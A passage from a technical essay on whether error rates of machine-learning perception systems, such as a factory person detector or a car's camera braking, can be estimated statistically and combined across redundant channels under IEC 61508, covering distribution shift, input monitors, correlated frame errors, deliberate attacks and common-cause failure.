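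Braband and Schäbe also calculate a probability for a model's errors, but they attribute part of the randomness to training. Littlewood's argument doesn't depend on training being random, and it also applies to hand-written programs. It doesn't change the definition of systematic failure.

### Errors in clear weather, rain and low sun

Nobody can list all the inputs on which a neural network fails, so engineers group inputs by conditions they can recognize. Suppose a car brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian stepping into its path, and each such pedestrian is one demand. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

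| Conditions | Share of demands | Probability of error | Contribution to PFD | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | about 8% |
| Rain | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | about 8% |
| Low sun | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 85% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.000118 | 100% |

The total error rate is about one in 8,500 demands. Low sun accounts for only 1 percent of demands but about 85 percent of the errors. Removing every error on clear days would lower the total by less than 8 percent, while halving the errors in low sun would lower it by 42 percent.

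The failure probability of 0.01 in low sun is an average over details that nobody recorded. The camera might fail every time the sun reflects off a wet road behind a pedestrian in pale clothes, which happens in one low-sun demand in 100, and never otherwise. Dividing the demands into finer groups moves the probabilities toward 0 and 1, and for a single exact image the probability is either 0 or 1. The averages hold only while the mix of conditions within each group stays the same, so the 0.01 may not apply in a city with different roads.

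### What testers have to assume

Testers can estimate the PFD without knowing which inputs cause failures, by sampling demands and counting the failures. Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for this. The first is that the inputs in the sample and in future use must have identical distributions, not merely similar ones. Their example is software that stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The combination never appears in the operating records, but a new application occasionally sends it, so the software fails there although the two profiles differ in just one input.

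Photographs that developers collected to cover many postures are not a sample from the operational profile. Testers can include extra demands from a rare group, such as those in low sun, provided they sample fairly within the group and weight its result by the group's real share.

The demands used to estimate a failure probability should be independent. At 20 images a second, a recording of 100,000 images lasts about 83 minutes and contains only about 14 demands. A worker who crouches for 30 seconds causes 600 wrong outputs, but these are one failure with one cause, so the tester should count entries instead of images. Even entries may not be independent if the same three people in the same overalls walk in all day.

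If the detector also filters successive images, its output depends on what it has stored as well as on the current image. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with such memory by treating a whole sequence as one input. For the detector, one input would be everything the camera records from when a person enters until the person leaves. The designers would have to clear the filter before the next entry so every demand starts from the same state.

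Ladkin and Littlewood require testers to record every failure, including those that other events hide. When the detector misses a person, it reports an empty zone. If a colleague is standing next to the missed worker, the press stops because of the colleague, and nothing shows that the detector missed the worker. People reviewing the recordings may also overlook workers who are hard to see, and the detector is likely to have missed those same workers. If reviewers overlook one miss in five, the measured failure rate is a fifth below the true rate.

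An estimate of failure probability applies only to the version of the system that testers examined, so they have to start a new count after any retraining.

A system may also have dependencies that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a moderately critical application whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

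Some systems come close to meeting all these conditions. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Demands on a reactor protection system may come a year apart, so they are plausibly independent. The software needed a PFD of only 10⁻³ or better, because the plant also had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the software met this target.

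The person detector has one advantage over such software, because it fails often enough for testers to count the failures. A detector that misses one in 10,000 entries would miss about ten in a test of 100,000 independent entries, which is enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. The estimate doesn't help the maker claim a SIL, since the rate is far above the SIL 1 limit.

### Operating history and Annex D of IEC 61508

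IEC 61508 already contains a method of this kind in Annex D of Part 7, which gives guidance for existing software with a record of use. An engineer counts the demands or hours the software has handled without failure, chooses a confidence level of 95 or 99 percent, and looks up the SIL that this record supports. For a function with rare demands, 4,600 failure-free demands are needed to support SIL 2 at 99 percent confidence.

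The annex fits poorly with the rest of the standard, which gives software no failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood argue that the software inherits a reliability requirement from the safety function, because the function cannot work if the software doesn't. They know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately shown assessors that the software meets this requirement.

Ladkin (2016) criticized the annex itself in a talk, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. He quoted its opening paragraph, which recommends the approach particularly for operating systems, library modules and compilers, and called that recommendation "woefully misleading". He also noted that the annex mixes up the Bernoulli and Poisson models and that its text had not changed since 1997.

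Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate the problem with operating systems using a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours and wants to claim SIL 3. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so one trial lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is the whole sequence of inputs received in between. The same sequence is very unlikely to occur twice. They conclude that the client would have to show that exactly the recorded sequences will occur again, which they consider implausible.

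Taken literally, this argument would also rule out a failure probability for the person detector, because no camera image repeats exactly. But their own definition of PFD requires only that inputs come from the same distribution. Two polls can likewise question different voters, as long as both samples come from the same population. For the operating system, it is hard in practice to show that two sets of very long and varied sequences share a distribution. A detector that treats each entry separately has far shorter trials, and engineers can compare at least some properties of the entries, such as light and posture.

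In theory, the maker of the detector could collect operating history quickly. The fleet of 1,000 presses runs for five million hours a year and would face 50 million demands in that time. But the record would be useless unless something detected the misses. While the maker collects this history, a light curtain, which stops the press when someone breaks a beam, could both protect people and check the model.

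Ladkin reports that many aerospace engineers refuse to use statistics for critical software because the necessary records mostly do not exist, the assumptions are impractically precise, and the reasoning is easy to misuse. He agrees and says the same reasons apply outside aerospace. Assessors have told him of clients who take a number of operating hours from their files, put it into the formula and announce a SIL. In 2024, he wrote that statistical techniques could in theory evaluate trained models, but that they were controversial for safety-related software.

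The third edition of IEC 61508 revises Annex D. A German working group that Ladkin chaired was meant to contribute, but he wrote in an October 2022 message that the group had fallen apart (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). He found almost universal agreement that Annex D was not enough, but much disagreement about what to add.

In the 2025 draft, IEC retitles the annex "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements". The draft has separate tables for demands and for hours, and its headings cover when operating history is a guide to future use, advice on deployment, and examples of difficulties with statistical modelling. These are largely the subjects that Ladkin and Littlewood found missing. Another heading covers claims that software is "proven in use", one of the standard's routes for accepting existing software. The annex is still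 guidance in the draft. In its summary of the final text, IEC mentions "new wording, explanations and examples" without giving details.

Neither the headings nor the summary mentions machine learning. In any case, a manufacturer with a newly trained detector will have no operating history to evaluate.

### Reliability models for neural networks

Some researchers have adapted the calculation to neural networks, starting from the premise that a test on one photograph reveals little about similar images. A network may correctly classify a photograph of a crouching worker but miss him after a small change in brightness. Engineers call resistance to such changes local robustness, and can measure it by generating many slight variations of an image and counting how often the output becomes wrong.

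Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, combine this measurement with the operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that one correct answer applies throughout a cell. For each cell they estimate the probability that an input in use will fall there, and the fraction of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies. The probability of misclassification per input is then

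Σ (probability of the cell) × (fraction misclassified in the cell).

For example, suppose inputs fall into three cells with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network misclassifies none of the inputs in the first cell, one in 10,000 in the second and one in 500 in the third. The overall probability of misclassification is 0 + 0.00003 + 0.0002, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. The calculation is the same as in the weather table, but the cells are much smaller and the error fractions come from variations around known images. A robustness score alone would give equal weight to a weakness that users meet every day and one they never meet.

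The method also produces a confidence level for the result. Zhao and colleagues tried a prototype on simplified cases and acknowledged that data with known correct answers are scarce and that computation grows with the size of the problem. Even if 20 features were enough to describe an image, dividing each into ten steps would give 10²⁰ cells, nearly all of them without a test image. The estimate for an empty cell has to come from assumptions about how the profile and the network behave between the known images, and the crouching worker behind a pallet may well be in such a cell.

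Researchers also disagree about how much an assurance argument can rest on such numbers. Rueß and Burton (2022) argue in *Safe AI* that fixed lists of prescribed activities and criteria do not work well for AI systems. They propose that engineers measure the uncertainty from each source and reduce it until the whole system's behaviour is tolerably certain. Parts of the system without such uncertainty are the deterministic case, and engineers can keep using the established methods for them.

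Robin Bloomfield, a colleague of Littlewood and Strigini, and John Rushby of SRI International put less trust in the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they write that assuring a critical component traditionally requires a nearly complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore want designers to rely on the model as little as possible and to guard it with simpler components. They concede that this is hard when the guard has to perceive the surroundings, as it must in a self-driving car. On this approach, a measured error rate can be useful evidence but cannot replace an understanding of the model's behaviour.

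### The dispute over software failure probabilities

Other engineers reject failure probabilities for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) give the fullest recent statement of this position in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They accept that a run of a program either succeeds or fails, but they deny that the probability of success is usually the same on each run. In one of their examples, a program's counter returns to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong output. Testers could watch 65,535 correct runs, become highly confident, and see the next run fail. Another program does not handle 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day.

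Daniels and Tudor conclude that such models lead to exaggerated confidence in testing and service history. They support the position of DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. They note that in nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178C and its predecessor, no one has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. They propose better requirements and formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program matches its specification.

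Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that both examples break the rules of the method. In the first, the outcome depends on earlier runs, so the runs are not independent trials. Resetting the program to a known state before each run would make them independent. In the second, the date is an input, and the sample cannot include future dates. Littlewood and Strigini called a failure to sample the dates "a textbook mistake", which is no reason to give up statistical evidence.

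These replies are correct about the mathematics, but in practice engineers may not know every input that a program reads. Ladkin can dismiss the leap-year example because he knows that the program reads the date. Engineers who did not know this would have had no reason to distrust their four years of data, and Ladkin acknowledges that unrecognized inputs are a practical problem that every evaluation has to address. The problem is harder with a trained model, because its developers often don't know which features of an image it uses. The counter example matters less for a detector that processes each image on its own. Daniels and Tudor allow that a constant probability may be a fair assumption for a simple interlock that stores nothing.

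The proposal to rely on proof instead doesn't transfer to the person detector, which has no complete specification.

Littlewood and Strigini also responded to Daniels and Tudor's appeal to the aviation record. They found the record extraordinarily impressive, but argued that using 30 years of good experience as proof is itself a statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems had reached the required reliability and that following the standard was the reason.

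A related objection is that people can use a failure probability as a substitute for a rigorous process. In a 2015 message, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Tudor complained that ill-informed users, including some in government, take what standards say about software reliability at face value. He wanted IEC to remove the subject from IEC 61508, or at least add a clear disclaimer that not everyone considers the approach viable. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Jones (2022) doubted that enough was known to write detailed guidance, because hardly anyone does empirical research on software testing.

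This could happen with a trained model. A manager with a measured miss rate of one in 10,000 may see little point in paying for a specification of the training data or a second review of the labels. If the test photographs come from the same incomplete collection as the training photographs, the gaps in that collection explain both the low measured rate and the neglected work.

Defenders of probabilities don't ask anyone to give up process rigor. Ladkin and Littlewood write that statistical evaluation alone is rarely enough and that assessors usually also need to analyse the design. Littlewood and Strigini warn that developers who avoid measurement may instead rely on the assurance that they followed best practice. Ladkin describes a colleague whose company makes sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. The sensors predate IEC 61508:2010, so under the standard's nominal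 requirements the company would have to rewrite reliable software before using it in a new safety application, and the new version might contain new faults.

Ladkin and Littlewood also cite work by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo that combines evidence of freedom from faults with the record of failure-free operation in one probability calculation. If good development gives engineers 95 percent confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, the chance that it never fails dangerously is at least 95 percent, however many demands it meets. This doesn't work for the person detector, because once it has missed a single worker, the chance that it has no dangerous fault is zero.

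Bishop's approach assumes that faults exist and that developers correct each one when it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ stays hidden for T hours with probability e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λT). This is largest when λ = 1/T, at about 0.37/T. If a program started with ten faults, its expected failure rate after a million hours of use is therefore at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The bound holds only if corrections do not introduce new faults and engineers can put an upper limit on the number of original ones. Engineers cannot be confident that a trained model meets either condition, since retraining may create new errors and nobody knows how to count the faults in a set of weights.

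## Whether an error rate measured in testing holds in use

Three of the four views assign a number to machine-learning errors, and each number is valid only if the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

Hardware engineers face a milder version of this problem. A memory chip wears out faster in a hot cabinet, and for many wear mechanisms the Arrhenius equation gives the ratio of the rates at two temperatures, T₁ and T₂, in kelvin:

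ratio = exp[(E / k) · (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

E is the activation energy, which testers measure for each mechanism, and k is Boltzmann's constant. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common value, a chip at 75 °C wears out about four times as fast as one at 55 °C. An engineer can therefore correct the rate for a new site by measuring the temperature there. Similar formulas exist for voltage and humidity. There is no such short list of stresses for a trained model, whose errors may depend on the angle of the sun, the colour of a worker's overalls or the shape of a pallet.

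### A change in the mix of conditions

The automatic braking system in the weather example had an error probability of 0.000118 per demand when 1 percent of demands came in low sun. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the car in a northern country, where the winter sun stays near the horizon, and low sun now accounts for 15 percent of demands and clear days for 76 percent:

| Conditions | New share of demands | Probability of error | Contribution to PFD |
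|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 76% | 0.00001 | 0.0000076 |
| Rain | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |
| Low sun | 15% | 0.01 | 0.0015 |
| Total | 100% | | about 0.0015 |

The total is 13 times as high as before, which moves it from the numerical band of SIL 3 to that of SIL 2, although the model is unchanged. Each additional percentage point of demands that occur in low sun adds about 0.0001, nearly as much as the original total. The function therefore leaves the SIL 3 band once such demands exceed about 10 percent of all demands.

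An engineer can repeat this calculation for any market without a new test if the error probability is known for each condition, not only in total. Separate figures for low sun may be hard to get. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of perception for automated vehicles, several widely used collections of driving images include night and rain, but fewer mark glare, which covers low sun and strong backlighting. The survey concludes that current evaluations may underestimate the risk in the conditions where perception is least certain.

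The calculation also assumes that the 0.01 for low sun is the same in the north, which only new measurements can confirm.

### Losses on roads and in hospitals

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of driving on clear days and tested them, without retraining, on 3,134 images of fog, rain, snow and night. YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five in clear weather, found 55 percent of the people in clear daytime images, 47 percent in snow, 42 percent in rain and 36 percent at night. Even 55 percent is far too low for a safety function, so the changes between conditions are more useful than the rates themselves.

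The losses were also hard to predict. The detectors' accuracy scores, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, fell by 50 to 63 percent at night but by no more than 3 percent in fog. Some of the detailed results are weak. For example, YOLO11m's score for trucks fell by 91 percent at night, but the night images contained only 22 trucks.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to the conditions alone, but their design doesn't fully support this because the clear images came from one collection and the others from a second. Cameras, streets and labelling may have changed along with the weather. The small loss in fog suggests that the change of collection did little harm on average, but the study had no clear-day images from the second collection to confirm this.

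Hospitals provide more evidence, because researchers can test the same model on patients from elsewhere. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies that did so for CT or MRI scans. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The median loss was only about 0.03. They also cite a review of 86 algorithms, 81 percent of which did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by at least 0.10. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the average loss on two outside collections was 0.12.

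The AUC is a poor guide to safety because it doesn't depend on the threshold at which the model raises an alarm. Three of the studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed allow a comparison of misses and false alarms:

| Task | Misses, original data | Misses, outside data | False alarms, original data | False alarms, outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest CT | 12.1% | 16.6% | 12.8% | 8.8% |
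| Prostate cancer on MRI | 4% | 5% | 32% | 33% |
| Neck fractures on CT | 15% | 14% | 6% | 30% |

In the COVID-19 study the AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, but the share of missed patients rose by more than a third. In the neck-fracture study, where the outside patients were older, the drop in performance came entirely from false alarms. Under IEC 61508 these would be safe failures, although an operator who got five times as many might switch the system off. Suleman and colleagues rated the fracture study at high risk of bias because it compared 50 patients who had a fracture with 50 who did not, instead of taking patients as they arrived.

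A model can also lose accuracy on new data mainly by missing more cases. In *NeuroPlast*, a study of compact models for medical images, a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna missed 55 percent of melanomas there and 81 percent in images from Barcelona. By contrast, a pneumonia model from the same study, trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, still found 99.4 percent of pneumonia cases in a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh, but it classed about 40 percent of the normal X-rays as pneumonia.

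A model can lose accuracy just because its inputs come from a different machine. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners did worse on images from others. Testing on outside data can reveal this problem, but *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8 percent of the studies it covered included such tests.

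### What a monitor for unfamiliar inputs catches

A designer can try to detect the change while the system is running. The model's own confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but it does little to reveal missed objects. In the study by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m missed 64 percent of the people at night, yet its confidence scores matched its actual accuracy slightly better than in clear weather. Missed people have no confidence score, so the comparison leaves them out.

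A monitor can also measure how unfamiliar each image is. It stores the detector's internal values for the training images, finds the stored values closest to those for the new image, and raises an alarm if even these are far away. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested three monitors for unfamiliar inputs on a person detector and 2,693 ordinary photographs. Each monitor's threshold was set to allow false alarms on 5 percent of the images in which the detector missed nobody. The detector found 64.3 percent of the people without a monitor and 65.1 to 65.5 percent in the images that the monitors let through, so the monitors made almost no difference.

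The monitors can overlook a miss because an image that causes one can still look familiar. A crouching worker beside an ordinary pallet in ordinary light resembles many training images, so the monitor raises no alarm. A worker in a carnival costume would trigger an alarm even if the detector found him. The monitors did better on drawings, tattoos and other pictures unlike the training photographs, where unfamiliarity and failure more often occur together.

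Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on about 64,000 photographs, each labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision model. In the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5 percent of the people, with 57 percent fewer misses. On photographs of rain, snow and fog the improvement was smaller, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, or 16 percent fewer misses. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor also reaches 85 percent on new kinds of image, but their results average 34.2 percent over six such kinds. The monitor is itself a trained model, and its measured performance did not hold under changed conditions either.

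False alarms are also a problem, because the press camera sends 20 images a second and a false alarm on 5 percent of them would average one a second. The designer would have to make the system wait for several alarms in a row before stopping the press, and how well that works depends on how long false alarms and misses last.

### Misses that persist over successive frames

Successive images are nearly identical, so a model that errs on one will probably err on the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this dependence with two numbers. The probability that a trial fails is x, and the probability that another failure follows a failure is λ. If λ equals x, the trials are independent. The probability that n successive trials all succeed is

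(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n−1).

Salako and Zhao apply the formula to demands, but it also works for video frames. Suppose the person detector misses someone in one frame in 1,000. If the frames were independent, it would have a 37 percent chance of processing 1,000 frames without a miss. If λ is 0.99, so that a run of misses lasts 100 frames (five seconds) on average, the chance is 99 percent. A test of 1,000 frames without a miss is then almost no evidence that the detector's miss rate is below one in 1,000.

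In the same model, the correlation between successive frames is ρ = (λ − x) / (1 − x), and n frames give about as much information about the average miss rate as n(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) independent frames. With these figures ρ is 0.99, so the 1,000 frames are equivalent to about five independent ones.

In the extreme case, λ = 1, the system fails on either every trial or none. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a PFD just above 10⁻⁴ would then pass any number of tests with a probability of almost 0.9999. They also calculate the lowest confidence in a system that an assessor's beliefs allow. If the assessor gives only a 5 percent probability to positive correlation between tests, this lowest confidence rises with the number of successes, peaks, and then falls toward zero. It falls because the probability of an unbroken run of successes shrinks with its length if trials are independent,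 even for a good system, but stays the same if they are perfectly correlated. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and an assessor who can rule out strong correlation, for example because the system starts afresh before each demand, does not have to accept its result.

Resetting the software doesn't make the conditions around it independent from one trial to the next. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao explain that failures cluster because a system's inputs can enter a region that causes failure and stay there. For example, a self-driving car may make a series of mistakes after a sudden change in driving conditions. Their model links each trial only to the one before, so it can't represent a cause that returns with the season, such as low sun. Thousands of demands recorded between May and July could include very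 few from the weeks when the sun is low during the evening commute.

The length of a run of errors also affects whether it does any harm. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. The proportion of simulations without a collision rose with the share of time in which the car detected the vehicle ahead, but only up to about 75 percent. The longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. The motorway analysis in *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) found that false alarms mattered only if they lasted more than a second and made the car brake hard throughout. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety argument based on patterns of misperception over a whole drive, leaving out harmless ones such as failing to detect a distant car.

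The person detector has half a second to find someone, so the important figure is how often it misses them in ten frames in a row. If λ is 0.99 and the detector misses someone in one frame in 1,000, this happens about twice in every three hours that a person spends in view.

### Inputs that someone chooses

The calculations so far assume that nobody deliberately chooses inputs to cause a failure. The National Academies describe a 2018 experiment in which a model classified stop signs as speed-limit signs after researchers put a few stickers on them. Other researchers altered medical scans in ways that radiologists could not see but that made models misdiagnose the patient.

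An attacker might need only a strong lamp pointed at the braking system's camera to imitate low sun. If the attacker can always do this, the relevant error probability is 0.01, not 0.000118 or 0.0015. Even 0.01 may be too low, because an attacker who discovers that the system always fails when sunlight reflects off a wet road behind a pedestrian in pale clothes can wait for that scene, which raises the probability to 1. A monitor may not help, since Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could miss images designed to fool both the detector and the general-purpose vision model.

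Ladkin argues that the usual definition of risk, a combination of the probability and severity of harm, doesn't fit deliberate attacks. He holds that security risk isn't a matter of chance and that attacks have no well-defined, measurable probability. An attacker looks for even the rarest weakness on purpose, so its rarity in the operational profile offers no protection.

IEC 61508 largely leaves malicious action to other standards. The draft third edition requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, but it sets no other normative (binding) requirements for malevolent action. IEC repeats this limit on the requirements in its summary of the final text. The draft refers readers to the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, the draft treats protective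 measures as essential in all later phases of the system's life. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a section on resilience to malicious inputs but sets no requirements. A SIL therefore implies no particular failure rate under attack.

A manufacturer could object that attempts can sometimes be counted. If a share a of all demands comes from people who always present low sun, and the rest follow the original profile, the PFD is

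(1 − a) · 0.000118 + a · 0.01.

The function stays in the SIL 3 band as long as a is below about 9 percent. For some systems, engineers could estimate a from a log. Factory workers annoyed by the press's stoppages may learn that the detector misses them when they crouch behind a pallet, and crouch there several times a shift. They mean no harm, but they are choosing the input. A second camera could record how often this happens, and the count might stay fairly stable from month to month.

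Ladkin still allows some use of likelihoods. He proposes dividing an attack into five stages that lead to success and estimating, for each stage the attacker may have reached, how likely the next one is. For the braking system, an attacker might obtain a car of the same type, search for scenes in which it fails, choose a place, set up the lamp and wait for a victim. An engineer may be able to judge how hard the search is, even without knowing whether anyone will begin it. The result is a list of stages and likelihoods, which can't be added to a hardware failure rate.

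Counting works less well against people who want to do harm, because successful attacks may leave no trace in the log. After someone publishes a trick that works, the share a can rise from almost nothing to a large value within days, and every car with the same model is vulnerable to it. A record of few attacks may only mean that nobody had a reason to attack. Even for the factory workers, the count would no longer apply once a new colleague showed the whole shift how to get past the detector.

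### What would settle the question for one system

Nobody can answer the question for trained models in general, but the maker of a particular system can do a good deal to answer it, most effectively by limiting where and when the system operates. If the braking system worked only on clear days and in rain, its error probability could not exceed 0.0001 for any mix of the two, as long as the figure for each condition held. However, an emergency brake that switches itself off in low sun cannot help a driver who needs it then. Limiting the environment is easier for the press, because its owner can fit blinds and fixed lamps, ban pallets near the zone, and have the press stop whenever the light falls outside the tested range.

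The manufacturer also has to log exposure, meaning how often each condition occurs in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes single unfamiliar inputs from shifts in the data as a whole, and says monitoring has to detect both. A monitor for single images would miss the shift from 1 to 15 percent low sun, since each image may look familiar. Suppose the manufacturer investigates whenever four or more of 50 demands occur in low sun. This would happen in about one in 600 batches at 1 percent low sun, and in 95 of 100 at 15 percent. Those 50 demands would contain only 0.08 errors on average, so the log would reveal the shift long before the errors did. The demands should come from different days and places, because one sunny evening affects every car in a city.

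Logs of known conditions can't show a change in something that nobody records, such as the colour of overalls. So the maker also has to measure the error rate again after any change in the model, the camera or the site. *Artificial Intelligence in Photodynamic Therapy*, a review of AI in a treatment that uses light-activated drugs, similarly advises clinics to set alert thresholds in advance and never to retrain a model automatically without version control. It also recommends running a new version alongside the old one before release, without letting the new one affect treatment.

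A new estimate is feasible for the press, because the fleet produces 100,000 entries in ten hours, which is enough if a reference sensor detects the entries the model misses. But those entries would all come from one day, in one season's light. To cover the rest of the year, the maker would have to keep recordings from every month and run each new version of the model on them.

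## Whether two machine-learning channels fail independently

At ten entries an hour, a person detector that misses one worker in 10,000 makes about 10⁻³ dangerous errors per hour, a hundred times the upper limit of SIL 1. Hardware engineers deal with a component this unreliable by installing two as separate channels, each able to stop the press on its own, so the function fails only if both channels fail at once. If a second model missed workers independently of the first, both would miss the same worker about once in 100 million entries, or 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That rate would meet SIL 2 and fit within the allowance left over by the detector's hardware.

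Some safety cases already depend on multiplying the error probabilities of separate channels. Gleirscher and colleagues designed an obstacle detector for freight trains that meets its limit only because they multiply these probabilities across six channels. The multiplication is valid only if a miss by one channel does not make the others more likely to miss.

### The beta factor

Even hardware doesn't fully meet that condition. Two relays in the same cabinet can fail because one fan stops or because one technician wires both wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they describe it with the beta factor β, the share of a channel's failures that hit both channels. If each channel fails with probability p on a demand, the pair fails with probability

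β · p + [(1 − β) · p]².

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p = 0.001 the results are:

| β | Shared failures | Coincidences | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 0.00001 | 0.00000098 | 0.000011 | about 90 times |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | 0.0001 | about 10 times |
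| 60% | 0.0006 | 0.00000016 | 0.0006 | 1.7 times |

If one failure in ten is shared, the pair fails about 100 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Almost all of its failures then come from shared causes, so a third channel would add little protection if the same causes affect it.

For hardware, engineers estimate β by scoring the defences against shared causes, such as separate cabling and different technologies, and usually get a few percent. IEC sets out the method in Part 6 of IEC 61508, and its 2025 draft adds estimates for redundant devices on one circuit board and for complex semiconductors. The method covers only hardware-related common-cause failures, so it gives no β for two trained models. For two copies of the same model β is 1, and the question is how far it falls when the models differ.

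### Why separately built programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. They hoped that programs written for the same task by teams that did not communicate would fail independently. Working at NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separate development does not guarantee this.

They imagined all the programs that different teams might write for one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call it the difficulty of the input. If two teams work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

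P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E stands for the average and Var for the variance. Engineers get (E[θ])² when they multiply the two failure probabilities. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. Since some inputs are nearly always harder than others, programs from separate teams will on average fail together more often than the multiplication predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36) rather than 25 percent, although neither coin affects the other. Seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails.

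The effect is much larger when the difficulty varies more. Suppose two teams separately develop the camera-based braking system from the weather example, and both systems end up with the same error probabilities:

| Conditions | Share of demands | One system errs | Both systems err | Contribution to joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00000000009 |
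| Rain | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000000009 |
| Low sun | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 100% | 0.000118 | | about 0.000001 |

Multiplying the totals gives 0.000118², or about 0.000000014. The actual joint failure probability is about 70 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from low sun. When one system fails, the sun is probably low, and in low sun the other system fails once in 100 demands. The pair still fails only about 1/118 as often as a single system, which corresponds to a β of a little under 1 percent.

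Even this figure may be too low, because it assumes that the two systems err independently within each kind of weather. If the 0.01 for low sun comes entirely from one type of scene in which both systems always fail, the joint failure probability is 0.0001, which is hardly better than one system alone. Under Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions, dividing the conditions more finely can raise the calculated figure but never lower it, so a table with three kinds of weather gives a lower limit.

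Adding more versions helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical distribution of difficulty in which the average program fails on about two demands in 10,000. Majority voting among five versions reduced the failure probability by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ took 17 versions, compared with five under independence. Extra versions can also do harm. If more than half of all teams get an input wrong, a larger group of versions is more likely to have a wrong majority on it.

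### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Eckhardt and Lee had no measured difficulties to put into their formula. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption directly. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the same program, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests.

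They then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas their statistical test implies about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

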